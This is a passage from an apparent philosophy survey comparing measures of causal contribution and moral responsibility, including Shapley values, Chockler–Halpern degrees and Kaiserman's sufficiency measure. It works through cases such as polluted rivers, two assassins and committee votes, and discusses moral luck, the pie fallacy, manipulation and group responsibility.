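| Order | Total after each discharge | Firm whose discharge kills the fish |
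|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 50, 80, 110 | Firm 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 50, 80, 110 | Firm 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 30, 80, 110 | Firm 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30, 60, 110 | Firm 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30, 80, 110 | Firm 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 60, 110 | Firm 1 |

Firm 1 crosses the threshold in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Firms 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. The but-for test would make firm 1 the only cause, although its 50 units alone would not have killed any fish. Counting critical sets gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

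With many contributors, it is easier to use a formula than to list every order. Let v(S) be the harm that a group S would have caused without anyone else, s the number of people in S, and n the number of people in total. The share of person i is the sum, over every group S that includes i, of

[(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which the rest of the group arrives first, then i, then everyone else. The second is the harm that i adds by joining the rest of the group.

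The Shapley value also applies to harms that grow in stages, because v(S) can be any amount. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez 2016) discusses such harms at length. Suppose a driver causes an injury that costs the victim £60,000, and a surgeon who treats it carelessly adds another £40,000. If we add the driver first, he adds £60,000 and the surgeon adds £40,000. If we add the surgeon first, she adds nothing, because there is no injury to treat, and the driver then adds the full £100,000. Averaging over the two orders gives £80,000 for the driver and £20,000 for the surgeon. A judge can use weights to reflect their faults, but the weights affect only how the two divide the additional £40,000, and the driver always pays the £60,000 he would have caused alone.

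Shapley proved that only his rule has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the whole. Someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. People who play the same role get the same share. When two cases are combined, each person's share is the sum of their shares in the separate cases.

Ferey and Dehez defend the last property, additivity, with the example of a lake that contains two fish farms. Pollution from A and B overdetermines the destruction of one farm, and pollution from B and C overdetermines the destruction of the other. If each farm was worth £100,000, A and C should pay £50,000 each and B should pay £100,000. It would be unfair if these amounts depended on whether a court heard one case or two.

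Braham and van Hees doubt that additivity makes sense for causation. Combining two situations can produce a quite different causal structure, and they see no reason why contributions in the new structure should follow from contributions in the old ones. Their doubt about causation is fair, even if additivity is a sensible rule for courts. But giving up additivity isn't enough to avoid the Shapley value. Ferey and Dehez cite a 1985 proof by Young that it is also the only rule under which the shares add up to the whole, equal contributors get equal shares, and nobody's share falls unless that person adds less to some group.

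Counting critical sets violates the last of these. Suppose companies A, B, C and D each release a chemical into a river, and the fish die. In one version, A's and B's chemicals are deadly together, and so are C's and D's. In another, A's and B's are deadly together, and so are B's, C's and D's. A is critical to the same three sets in both versions: A and B alone, A and B with C, and A and B with D. So A adds the same to every group, and its Shapley value is 1/4 both times. But when critical sets are counted, A's share is 3 out of 12 in the first version and 3 out of 10 in the second, because the other companies' counts have changed. This difference is hard to accept if the share is supposed to describe what A did, but less surprising if it only compares A with the others.

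### The same vote under four measures

The five-member committee shows how much the measures can differ. To find the Shapley value, we imagine the votes arriving in a random order. Voter 1 decides the result unless at least three others have arrived before him. He is equally likely to be in any of the five places and decides the result if he is in one of the first three, so his share is 3/5. The other four voters have identical roles, so they divide the remaining 2/5 equally and get 1/10 each.

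Chockler and Halpern's measure uses N, the number of votes that must change before the result depends on a given voter. For voter 1, two votes must change so that no more than two of the others support x. For voter 2, voter 1 and one of voters 3, 4 and 5 must switch. N is therefore 2 for everyone, and everyone has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

| Measure | Voter 1 | Each of voters 2–5 | Total |
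|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sets | 1/13 | 3/13 | 1 |
| Critical sets | 11/23 | 3/23 | 1 |
| Shapley value (calculated here) | 3/5 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Chockler–Halpern degree (calculated here) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

Voter 1 contributes less than the others under the first measure, more under the next two, and the same under the last. The equal degrees are correct because Chockler and Halpern's measure, unlike the others, is of how close the result came to depending on each vote, and it was equally close for all five. The measure doesn't count the different ways the result could have come to depend on a vote.

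The count of critical sets and the Shapley value give different results because they weight the sets differently. Voter 1 is critical to one set of one, four sets of two and six sets of three. Braham and van Hees count each of these eleven sets once, so the sets of three contribute most to the total. The Shapley value gives each size of set the same total weight, so the single set of one counts as much as the four sets of two together or the six sets of three together.

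The vote gives us no reason to prefer one of these weightings to the other. The members may have raised their hands at the same moment, so we can't appeal to the order in which they voted. The choice of weighting hardly matters if we only want to know who contributed most. But if the five were polluters who had to share a loss of £1 million, the first would pay £600,000 under the Shapley value and about £478,000 under the count of critical sets.

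### Dividing acts into units

We also have to decide what counts as one act. Braham and van Hees imagine three firms that each dump a different toxin into a river, where any one of the toxins would have killed all the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. Now suppose firm 1 had taken over firm 3's business and dumped both firms' toxins. If we treat everything a firm does as one act, firms 1 and 2 get 1/2 each, although the same toxins enter the river. Braham and van Hees think firm 1 should get 2/3, so they treat the dumping of each toxin as a separate act, calculate a share for each act, and add up each firm's shares.

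They extend this method to different amounts of a single toxin. Firm 1 dumps 2 litres and firm 2 dumps 0.5 litres, and it takes 1 litre to kill the fish. Half a litre divides evenly into all three quantities, so we treat each half-litre as an act. There are five acts, four from firm 1 and one from firm 2. Any two are enough to kill the fish, so a half-litre is critical only in a set of exactly two. Each half-litre can pair with any of the other four, so each is critical to four sets and gets a 1/5 share. Firm 1's share is therefore 4/5, and firm 2's is 1/5.

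If we instead treat each firm's discharge as one act, firm 1 gets all of the responsibility, because its 2 litres were enough alone and firm 2's half-litre is not critical to any set. The Shapley value gives the same answers as the count of critical sets, whichever units we choose. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, firm 1's degree of responsibility is 1. Firm 2's is 1/2 if firm 1 could have dumped half a litre, and 0 if firm 1's only alternative was to dump nothing. So the disagreement over whether a small contribution is a cause when a larger one was enough alone is also a disagreement over which units to count.

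If we divide the toxin into half-litres, which may seem fairer to firm 1, the counting adds very little. Equal units of the same toxin always get equal shares, so each firm's share is its proportion of the total volume. The shares would still be 4/5 and 1/5 if it took all 2.5 litres to kill the fish. A company that dumps nine of the ten units needed to wipe out a species likewise gets 9/10 if we count units and 1/2 if we count companies. The 9/10 follows directly from our choice of units. If one firm had released a toxin and the other had warmed the water, there would be no obvious common unit to choose.

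Dividing up acts can also give wrongdoers an unfair advantage. Suppose a vandal throws three rocks at a window at once, and any one of them would have broken it. We have to take away two throws before the result depends on the third, so each throw has a Chockler–Halpern degree of 1/3. But the window would not have broken if the vandal had thrown nothing. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) addresses this problem for agents who make a series of decisions. It extends Chockler and Halpern's measure so that agents can't reduce their own degree by increasing the number of their acts that would have to change. The extended measure also depends on how many of the causes an agent took part in.

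### What a table of outcomes leaves out

Braham and van Hees describe each situation with a game form, which works like a table listing every combination of choices people could make and the outcome of each. It leaves out anything that happens between the choices and the outcome, so Beckers objects that it cannot represent indirect causes.

His counterexample is a case of late preemption, in which the faster of two assassins kills the victim just before the other's bullet arrives. The table is the same as if both bullets had struck together, so each assassin gets a share of 1/2. A causal model can avoid this by recording whose bullet hit, as it does for Suzy and Billy. Beckers concedes in a note that a more detailed kind of game, which shows moves in sequence, might do this too.

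The objection applies equally to the Shapley value, which uses only the amount of harm that each group would have caused. Either assassin alone would have killed the victim, and so would both together, whether or not the second bullet arrived too late. We can repair both measures by first using a causal model to remove acts that were not causes. Both then assign all the responsibility to the faster assassin.

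This repair is not enough when one person's act influences another's. Beisbart and Bovens describe a majority vote among three people, A, B and C, in which B always copies A. All three vote no. If we change A's vote and hold the others fixed, the proposal still fails. But if A had voted yes, B would have done the same, and the proposal would have passed.

A causal model can represent this with an equation that makes B's vote depend on A's. Chockler and Halpern's measure then gives A a degree of 1 and B and C a degree of 1/2 each. This case is harder to handle with a measure that divides a fixed total. If we count three separate votes, each person gets 1/3, which ignores A's influence on B. If we treat B's vote as merely an effect of A's, A gets the whole total. Neither answer seems right, because A influenced the result partly through a vote that was still B's own.

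## Two assassins and two measures of contribution

In Two Assassins, either bullet alone would have killed V, while in Hardy Victim, V was so tough that both bullets were needed to kill V. A fires the same shot and V dies in both cases. The Moral Difference Puzzle, as Bernstein calls it, is whether A is more responsible for the death in one case than in the other.

Counting doesn't settle how much A contributed, because two measures give different answers for Hardy Victim. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives A a degree of 1/2 in Two Assassins and 1 in Hardy Victim, since A alone could have changed the result only in Hardy Victim. If we instead count the sufficient sets to which A's shot is critical, A's share is 1/2 in both cases.

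### The case for each answer

One could argue that A is equally responsible in the two cases because A acts in the same way with the same intentions in both, and how things turn out makes no difference to responsibility. Bernstein rejects this argument because it disconnects responsibility from what people actually cause. She accepts the proportionality principle, on which an agent's responsibility for an outcome is, other things equal, proportionate to the agent's causal contribution to it. But this principle rules out equal responsibility only if A's contribution differs between the cases, so we need a way to compare contributions.

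If causing a death means producing it, as a push produces a fall, then A's bullet did everything needed to kill the victim in Two Assassins but only part of what was needed in Hardy Victim. A therefore seems fully responsible in the first case and partly responsible in the second.

We can also compare the cases by what depended on A. A could have saved V by holding fire only in Hardy Victim, so A's shot seems to matter more there. Bernstein supports this with an example of five soldiers, each at a button. A weapon aimed at innocent children will launch only if all five press, and the soldiers know this. Four press and one refuses, so the children live, and the soldier who refuses seems to be the hero. Bernstein also imagines a hundred assassins who all press their buttons, though any one button would have been enough to send a deadly missile at V. Many people feel that the number of assassins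 makes each less responsible.

The example of the soldiers is weaker evidence than it seems. The hero's refusal was enough by itself to stop the launch, which would have gone ahead without it. The hero is therefore related to the children's survival in the same way that the lone shooter in One Assassin is related to V's death, and deserves full credit on either comparison. We can't infer from the example how much each soldier would have contributed to the launch if all five had pressed.

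Bernstein concludes that the idea of causal contribution is indeterminate. We can make it precise in two reasonable ways that conflict, and she finds "no clear, principled rules" for choosing between them.

She also argues that existing theories of causation don't measure contribution in a way that suits judgements of responsibility. For example, the energy each person supplies seems to be a poor measure of production. Suppose a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician then breaks into the control system and launches it by pressing a button. The scientist supplied far more energy, yet the politician seems to have contributed more to the launch. Or suppose a launch takes two soldiers pressing two buttons, and one presses hers by dancing on it. The extra energy she uses doesn't make her more of a cause than her colleague.

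Carolina Sartorio describes the two comparisons without mentioning energy. We can ask how close a cause came to being necessary for the effect, or how close it came to being sufficient. Chockler and Halpern's measure is of the first kind, since it counts how many changes would make an act necessary.

### Kaiserman's measure

Kaiserman's measure is of the second kind. In *Causal Contribution*, Kaiserman (2016) argues that causation doesn't come in degrees, but that causes can contribute to a "causing" to different extents. In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) says that events collectively cause an outcome if and only if they were jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and none of them was redundant. Each of those events is then a cause.

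This is close to the strong NESS test, except that we hold fixed ordinary background conditions, such as that the gun works and that V doesn't duck. Pulling the trigger is then sufficient for V's death. Knowingly selling the killer the gun is not sufficient, because he might have lost it or changed his mind. The sale is still a cause if it belongs to a plurality that was sufficient, but it only contributes to a causing of the death.

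In *Cause and Context*, Kaiserman (2016) explains the idea by comparing causing with surrounding. Alice and Bob join hands around a tree. Neither has surrounded it alone, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributed more to the surrounding, because she came closer to reaching all the way round by herself.

A tree can also be surrounded twice, by two complete fences, and neither surrounds it any less because the other is there. On Kaiserman's account, Hardy Victim is like Alice and Bob's tree, because both shots contribute to a single causing. Two Assassins is like the tree with two fences, because each shot is a complete causing of V's death.

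Suppose that events X1 to Xn collectively caused Y, given background conditions b. The degree to which one of them, Xi, contributed to that causing is

P(Y | Xi and b) / [P(Y | X1 and b) + … + P(Y | Xn and b)]

Here P(Y | Xi and b) is the probability of Y given Xi and the background conditions b. It is an objective probability, like a fair coin's one in two chance of landing heads, so it doesn't depend on what anyone believed. The closer it is to 1, the closer Xi came to being sufficient for Y. Dividing by the sum makes the degrees for each causing add up to 1.

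*Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) applies the formula to a car crash with two causes, the driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rainstorm, the drunkenness contributed to degree 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rainstorm to degree 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

The formula gives A a degree of 1 in Two Assassins, where A's shot is the only member of its plurality, and 1/2 in Hardy Victim if the two assassins were equally likely to fire. So Kaiserman's measure, Chockler and Halpern's measure and the count of critical sets each give a different one of the three possible answers to Bernstein's puzzle.

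A harm can also have several overlapping causings. In Kaiserman's main example, a company's four-member committee votes unanimously to keep outdated equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes, the others have one each, and a decision needs three votes to pass. Suppose each member independently had a 50% chance of voting to keep the equipment. Given the chair's vote, the probability that the decision passes is 0.875, since it fails only if all three others oppose it. Given an ordinary member's vote, the probability is 0.625, since the decision passes if either the chair or both of the other ordinary members agree.

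| Who caused the injury together | Chair's degree | Degree of each other member involved |
|---|---|---|
| The chair and any one other member | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The three ordinary members | None | 1/3 |

There are three causings of the first kind and one of the second. The chair's extra vote is reflected in each causing the chair takes part in, as well as in their number.

If one ordinary member's vote makes the others more likely to vote the same way, her degree of contribution rises from 0.42 to about 0.5 in a causing she shares with the chair. But a mere correlation between votes isn't influence. If one member tends to vote yes in winter and the rest in summer, his yes vote is a sign that the others will vote no, but it doesn't make them do so. Kaiserman removes such correlations by asking how probable the injury would be if something from outside, such as a gun to the member's head, had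 forced the vote.

The measure also does well on a case that Bernstein thinks the leading theories can't handle. Joe's rent is $800. Two friends owe him $500 each, two others owe him $300 each, and none of them pays, so he loses his home. The friends who owed $500 seem more responsible. If each friend had a 50% chance of paying, the probability that Joe falls short is 0.625 given that a particular $500 friend defaults, and 0.5 given that a particular $300 friend does. One $500 friend and both $300 friends form a plurality whose defaults were enough to leave Joe short, with none redundant. Within that plurality, the $500 friend's degree is about 0.38 and the others' are about 0.31 each.

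But the measure is very sensitive to the surroundings. Beebee and Kaiserman compare two people who drive munitions to the front line. If many others would have made the first driver's trip, he probably contributes little to the threat that the munitions pose. If the second driver was the only person available and went out of his way to make the trip, he may contribute a great deal. The measure's denominator explains the difference. With other drivers standing by, the remaining causes are nearly sufficient without the first driver, so their degrees rise and his falls. This also means that he is far from necessary, so a measure built on closeness to sufficiency depends on closeness to necessity too.

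### Five polluted rivers

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs think we can choose between the two ideas by looking at easier cases than the assassins. They give five versions of their river example. In each, it takes ten units of chemicals to wipe out the fish, and the fish die out. They assume that the companies are alike in everything relevant to responsibility except their causal contributions.

In the table, each company's discharge counts as a single act. The table compares Chockler and Halpern's measure with the count of critical sets that Braham and van Hees derive from the NESS test in *Degrees of Causation*. It also includes Kaiserman's measure.

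| River | Units discharged | Chockler–Halpern | Braham–van Hees | Kaiserman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 9, B 1 | 1 each | 1/2 each | Depends on the probabilities |
| 2 | A 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A 5, B 5 | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each, if equally probable |
| 4 | A 10, B 10 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| 5 | A 10, B 10, C 10 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1 each |

In River 1, company A seems more responsible than B for the extinction, although the fish would have survived if either company had not discharged. A also seems more responsible in River 2, where its discharge was enough to cause the extinction, than in River 3, where its five units would not have been enough alone. From these comparisons, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs derive condition (a), that a measure should not automatically give the same value to every cause that was necessary for an effect.

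Their other condition comes from Rivers 4 and 5, where A does exactly the same thing in both cases. They see no reason why A should be less responsible because C has also poisoned the river, since there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide. So (b) a measure should not reduce a cause's contribution merely because further independent causes are present. The condition is limited to independent causes because if B's chemicals partly neutralize A's, A's discharge may no longer be enough to kill the fish, and its contribution can fall.

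Chockler and Halpern's measure violates both conditions. It assigns degree 1 to every necessary cause, and A's degree drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when C joins. Any measure of closeness to necessity will also violate them, because a necessary cause is already as close to necessity as possible, and adding a redundant cause moves the others further from it.

Braham and van Hees's measure violates (b) in the same way. It also violates (a) if each discharge is one act, because a necessary act is critical to every sufficient set, so all the necessary acts in a case have the same count. Treating each unit of chemicals as an act avoids this in River 1, but the measure still violates (b) because A's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

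Not everyone will accept (b). Chockler and Halpern started from the intuition that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one, and Bernstein's case of a hundred assassins produces a similar reaction. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest that we are responding to what is normal. If a thousand companies pollute a river, polluting may look like accepted practice, and it is harder to do the right thing when nobody else does. That might partly excuse each company without reducing its causal contribution.

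This explanation fits the polluters better than the voters, who need no excuse for voting as they did. It also works only if people know what the others are doing, so we can test it by supposing that each of the hundred assassins believes he is alone. An assassin then can't plead that everyone else was doing it, and it becomes much harder to see why the other ninety-nine should count in his favour. The explanation seems right, at least for harms.

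They also have an argument for (b) that doesn't rely on intuitions about responsibility. We use causes to predict and explain. Someone who knows that A dumped ten units can predict that the fish will die and explain why they died, whether or not B and C dumped anything. If knowing about A's discharge is as useful for both purposes in River 4 as in River 5, they see reason to give it the same degree in both. The argument is less decisive than it looks, because people also want to know causes in order to prevent things, and for that purpose A's discharge matters less with each additional polluter.

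### From the idea to a measure

The five rivers therefore support closeness to sufficiency, but not necessarily Kaiserman's way of measuring it. As Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs say, his account satisfies (a), since it allows necessary causes to have different degrees. But it can rank the polluters in River 1 the wrong way round. A's nine units were enough only if B dumped at least one, and B's one unit was enough only if A dumped at least nine. Suppose B was 80 per cent likely to dump at least one unit and A was 20 per cent likely to dump at least nine. A's degree is then 0.8 and B's is 0.2, as we would expect. If the probabilities were swapped, A's degree would be 0.2 and B's would be 0.8, although A still released nine tenths of the poison.

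The measure can also violate (b), as we can see by keeping the first set of probabilities and adding a company C, which dumps ten units and was 50 per cent likely to do so. C's discharge is a separate causing, but it raises the probability of extinction from 0.8 to 0.9 given A's discharge, and from 0.2 to 0.6 given B's. A's contribution to the causing it shares with B therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Here, contrary to Kaiserman's claim, dividing by the sum doesn't cancel out the effect of the outcome's being likely anyway.

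We could set C aside when we measure a causing in which it plays no part. But if we do the same with the committee, we lose the result that made the measure attractive. With the other two members set aside, the chair and the remaining member each need the other's support, so their degrees are equal despite the chair's extra vote.

For the rivers, we can measure closeness to sufficiency more simply by dividing what each company released by the ten units it took to kill the fish and capping the result at 1. This gives 0.9 and 0.1 in River 1, 1 in River 2, 0.5 each in River 3, and 1 for everyone in Rivers 4 and 5, which satisfies both conditions. But this measure works only when the contributions come in a common unit, so it can't compare the politician who launched the weapon with the scientist who put it on the pad.

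### Whether A could have saved V

To compare the assassins' contributions, we only need to know which shot came closer to being sufficient. A's shot was sufficient in Two Assassins but not in Hardy Victim, so on Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's view, A contributed more in Two Assassins. They argue that where intuition is unclear, we can follow the account that does best on the clear cases.

They still want to explain why many people feel pulled towards the opposite answer. Their explanation is that A could have prevented V's death by not shooting in Hardy Victim, but not in Two Assassins. They think A deserves extra blame for failing to use this ability, which is separate from how much he contributed. Other things are therefore not equal between the two cases, and the proportionality principle doesn't determine in which case A is more responsible overall.

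To show that the ability to prevent a harm is separate from contribution, they vary Two Assassins so that A could also have stopped B from shooting. A's shot is no closer to being necessary, because V would still have died if A had merely held fire. But A now seems more responsible, since he could have saved V and chose not to. They also argue that this ability matters in an all-or-nothing way. Adding a third assassin to Two Assassins moves each shot further from being necessary, but the assassins don't seem any less responsible.

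This account works well for people who know what they can prevent, like the soldiers at their buttons. It is harder to apply to Hardy Victim as Bernstein describes it. Each assassin thinks he is acting alone, so he believes V will live if he holds fire. He believes the same in Two Assassins, where he is wrong. His disregard for V's life is the same in both cases, and only luck determines whether he could really have prevented V's death. If he deserves extra blame in Hardy Victim, it is for passing up a chance to save V that he thought he had in both cases.

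### Proportionality luck

Both answers that find a difference between the cases make A's responsibility depend on V's toughness, which A neither controlled nor knew about. Bernstein calls this proportionality luck. V's toughness lowers A's responsibility on the sufficiency view and raises it on the necessity view.

Philosophers have long argued over a related kind of luck. Two drivers are equally careless, but a pedestrian steps in front of only one of them and is killed. If that driver is more responsible than the other because of the death, this is resultant moral luck, meaning luck in how one's acts turn out. Kant seems to leave no room for it. He wrote that a good will would keep its full worth even if it achieved nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel quotes this passage approvingly at the start of his 1979 article on moral luck. The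 debate was mostly about whether an act caused an outcome, as Demirtas (2022) observes in *Against resultant moral luck*, and philosophers have only recently taken more interest in how much the act contributed.

Proportionality luck differs from the drivers' luck because A is a cause of V's death in both cases, and only the size of A's contribution changes. Bernstein thinks such luck is common. For example, ten people might donate to relieve a famine when five donations are enough, and chance may determine whose money buys the food and whose goes to less urgent work.

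The proportionality principle makes responsibility depend on V's constitution, which is a matter of luck. One could object that responsibility can't depend on luck, but that premise would rule out much more than the principle. It implies that a driver who killed a pedestrian is no more responsible for a death than one who got home without hitting anyone, and that an assassin whose bullet arrives too late is as responsible as the one who killed V. Beebee and Kaiserman make a similar point about two people who intentionally start forest fires, one of which happens to go out before it does much harm. Anyone who thinks that only the arsonist whose fire kept burning is liable to suffer harm to save the victims already accepts some role for luck.

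Some philosophers, such as Talbert, accept the first premise when it is applied to blame. If he is right, the proportionality principle is false as a principle about blame, but so is any principle that makes blame depend on outcomes. As a principle about responsibility for an outcome, it gives luck no larger role than we already accept when we say that only someone who caused a death can be responsible for it.

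An intermediate position is that luck affects whether a person is responsible for an outcome but not how responsible they are. Causing V's death would then matter regardless of the size of the contribution. The drivers' case is consistent with this view, so the defender of proportionality needs cases where the size of the contribution alone affects how responsible someone is.

River 1 is supposed to be such a case, but A chose to release nine times as much as B, so we may be judging A more harshly for taking a greater risk. To separate contribution from risk, suppose that each company tips one sealed barrel into the river. By chance A's barrel holds nine units and B's holds one, and neither company could have known. It still sounds natural to say that A did more to kill the fish, but it is much less obvious that A is more responsible for their deaths. Someone who thinks the companies are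 equally responsible in this case has a reason to doubt the proportionality principle, and that reason doesn't depend on rejecting moral luck in general.

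## Whether responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided

Some therapists ask patients who feel guilty about a past event to divide a pie chart among everyone responsible for it. The more people the patient includes, the smaller the patient's own slice becomes. This assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount, and we make a similar assumption when we talk about sharing responsibility or shifting it from one person to another.

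Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, and that no one becomes less responsible simply because others are responsible too. He rejected what Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy, the assumption that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided among the people responsible.

Two Assassins adds to One Assassin a second shooter, B, whose equally deadly bullet strikes V at the same moment as A's. If responsibility for V's death has a fixed total, A has all of it in One Assassin but only part of it in Two Assassins. Yet A does the same thing with the same intention in both cases, and his bullet is enough to kill V in both. Kaiserman concludes that A is fully responsible in both. In Two Assassins B is fully responsible as well, so the two do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them.

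This won't persuade someone who thinks B's bullet reduces A's causal contribution, as it does under Chockler and Halpern's measure. But we can avoid that dispute by keeping both bullets and changing only what B believes. Suppose B reasonably thought his gun held blanks, so he isn't responsible for the death. If the total is fixed, A would then bear all of the responsibility, but only part of it if B had known the gun was loaded. It is hard to see why A's responsibility should depend on what B believed about his own gun.

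Zimmerman and Kaiserman both accept a principle that Kaiserman calls Individualism: facts about an agent, an outcome and the relations between them fully explain how responsible the agent is for the outcome. Other people can still cause those facts. Suppose B secretly gives A a drug that makes A uncontrollably violent, and A injures V. A isn't responsible, because he had no control over what he did. B caused this lack of control, but we don't need to mention B to explain why it excuses A.

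Individualism is a claim about responsibility, not liability. As with compensation, what A may be made to suffer can depend on other people. Suppose we can stop a threat only by killing A or B. If A is more responsible for the threat, arguably we may kill A but not B, however responsible B is.

### When the other cause was necessary

In Hardy Victim, V dies only because both bullets hit him. Zimmerman thought A is as responsible here as in One Assassin. A bullet never kills anyone without what he called the "co-operation" of other conditions, such as a clear line of fire and the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest. In Hardy Victim, B's shot is one of these conditions, and Zimmerman saw no reason why that should make A less responsible.

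Kaiserman disagrees, because he counts the clear line of fire as a background condition but B's shot as a cause. In Hardy Victim, A's shot therefore only contributed to causing the death, so A is less responsible than in One Assassin. The more B's shot contributed, the less responsible A is.

On Kaiserman's account, A's responsibility is reduced because his shot needed the second bullet, not because B is also responsible, so the account doesn't commit the pie fallacy. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself on a shelf, A's responsibility would fall by the same amount, even though nobody else would be responsible. The table compares A's responsibility in several cases with his responsibility in One Assassin.

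| Case | With a fixed total | Zimmerman | Kaiserman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Assassins | Less | Same | Same |
| Hardy Victim | Less | Same | Less |
| Hardy Victim, but B reasonably thinks his gun holds blanks | Same | Same | Less |
| Hardy Victim, but the second gun goes off by itself | Same | Same | Less |

Kaiserman's account includes a limited kind of fixed total, since the degrees of contribution to a single causing add up to 1. If killing V had taken a hundred bullets, from a hundred assassins who were equally likely to fire, each shot would have contributed 1/100. Accidents and lightning can also contribute, so this is not a total of responsibility. Still, on this account each assassin would be much less responsible than if he had killed V alone, and anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to reconsider Zimmerman's argument.

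### Do the voters share a pie?

Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy, which is the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. His reason is that Chockler and Halpern think each of a winning candidate's supporters is less responsible for the win when the vote is 11–0 than when it is 6–5.

The evidence comes from another pair of elections that Chockler and Halpern discuss, one won 1–0 and the other 100–99. Every winning vote was necessary, so each winning voter has a degree of responsibility of 1. But Chockler and Halpern accept that a voter in the larger election may feel his responsibility is more diffuse, and may protest that he wasn't the only one who voted that way. The larger election has no surplus votes to explain this feeling, but it does have more people who are responsible. Kaiserman suspects that the same feeling makes the 11–0 voters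 seem less responsible.

Chockler and Halpern can reply that their formula doesn't depend on this feeling. It gives the voters in the 1–0 and 100–99 elections the same degree of responsibility, as someone who rejects the pie fallacy should want. It also treats surplus causes the same way whether or not they are people. If an arsonist's match and a bolt of lightning are each enough to start a forest fire, the match has a degree of 1/2, just as it would if the other cause were a second arsonist's match.

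The formula even applies where nobody is responsible for anything. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) describes a computer system that must eventually grant every request, and that grants one request three times. Each grant has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

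Someone could accept both Individualism and the measure of how close an outcome came to depending on A's act, because that closeness is a relation between the act and the outcome. They would disagree with Kaiserman about whether closeness to necessity or to sufficiency matters, but would not be committing a fallacy.

This defence doesn't cover every use of the measure, because one proposed use does sound like dividing a fixed amount. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who can secure the future of their fishing only by acting together, and who collectively have a degree of blameworthiness close to 1. They suggest that the measure could help allocate this "group moral blameworthiness" to individuals, because it is meant to show how responsibility is "diffused in a group".

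### Manipulation

People also talk as if a manipulator could take over someone else's responsibility. Kaiserman compares three cases:

- Trolley: A runaway trolley is heading towards ten people. B diverts it onto another track, where it kills one person, V.
- Moral Coercion: A wants V dead, and sends the trolley towards the ten people because A knows that B will divert it towards V.
- Direct Manipulation: A has hypnotized B, and forces B to divert the trolley towards V.

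Some philosophers would say B isn't responsible for V's death in Moral Coercion, because the responsibility shifts to A. But B acts for the same reason in Trolley, to save ten people, and it shouldn't matter how they came to be in danger. So if B isn't responsible in Moral Coercion, B isn't responsible in Trolley either, even though there is nobody else in Trolley for the responsibility to shift to. Kaiserman thinks B is responsible in both cases. A may be more responsible than B in Moral Coercion, because A intended V's death, but someone can be fully responsible for an outcome without being the only person responsible for it.

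This is easier to accept if we keep responsibility separate from blame. Kaiserman isn't claiming that B did anything wrong or owes anyone compensation.

In Direct Manipulation, B is not responsible. B would have diverted the trolley anyway, given the chance, but because of the hypnosis B didn't act for any reason. In an intermediate case, neither the hypnosis nor the danger to the ten people would have been enough to make B act, but the two together were. B then acted partly for a reason, and is partly responsible. The more the hypnosis contributed to B's act, the less responsible B is. An accidental dose of a drug with the same effect on B's mind would excuse B just as much, so the hypnosis doesn't excuse B by transferring responsibility to A.

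Threats are harder to classify. If A threatens to hurt B unless B kills V, B may treat the threat as a reason and decide to kill, or may be so frightened that he acts on impulse. Kaiserman thinks B's responsibility depends on which of these happened, and we may not have enough evidence to know.

### Groups and their members

Some philosophers believe that a group can be an agent, and that it can be responsible for a harm even if none of its members is. Philip Pettit's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An inquiry found failings in the company's monitoring, design and safety procedures. Prosecutors charged seven employees with manslaughter. The case depended on whether the risk of sailing with open doors had been obvious to them, and it failed. Similar incidents had happened before,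 but communication within the company was so poor that nobody could prove the defendants knew about them.

One response to such cases is that the group's responsibility passes down to its members. Kaiserman objects by comparing two killers. One is a terrorist who kills V to help his organization. The other does the same, unaware that the organization has just expelled him. The organization may be responsible for the death only in the first case. If its members then received shares of its responsibility in place of their own, the terrorist could be less responsible than the expelled man, although they did the same thing for the same reason.

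Kaiserman also doubts that a group is ever responsible unless some individual was responsible at some point. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it crashes, but we hold the driver responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, the ferry company's staff might be responsible for earlier failing to improve its procedures, but only if some of them could have foreseen the danger then. Even if nobody could, Kaiserman sees no need to find responsible members before punishing the company. The punishment would harm its members, but sending a parent to prison also harms children who did nothing wrong.

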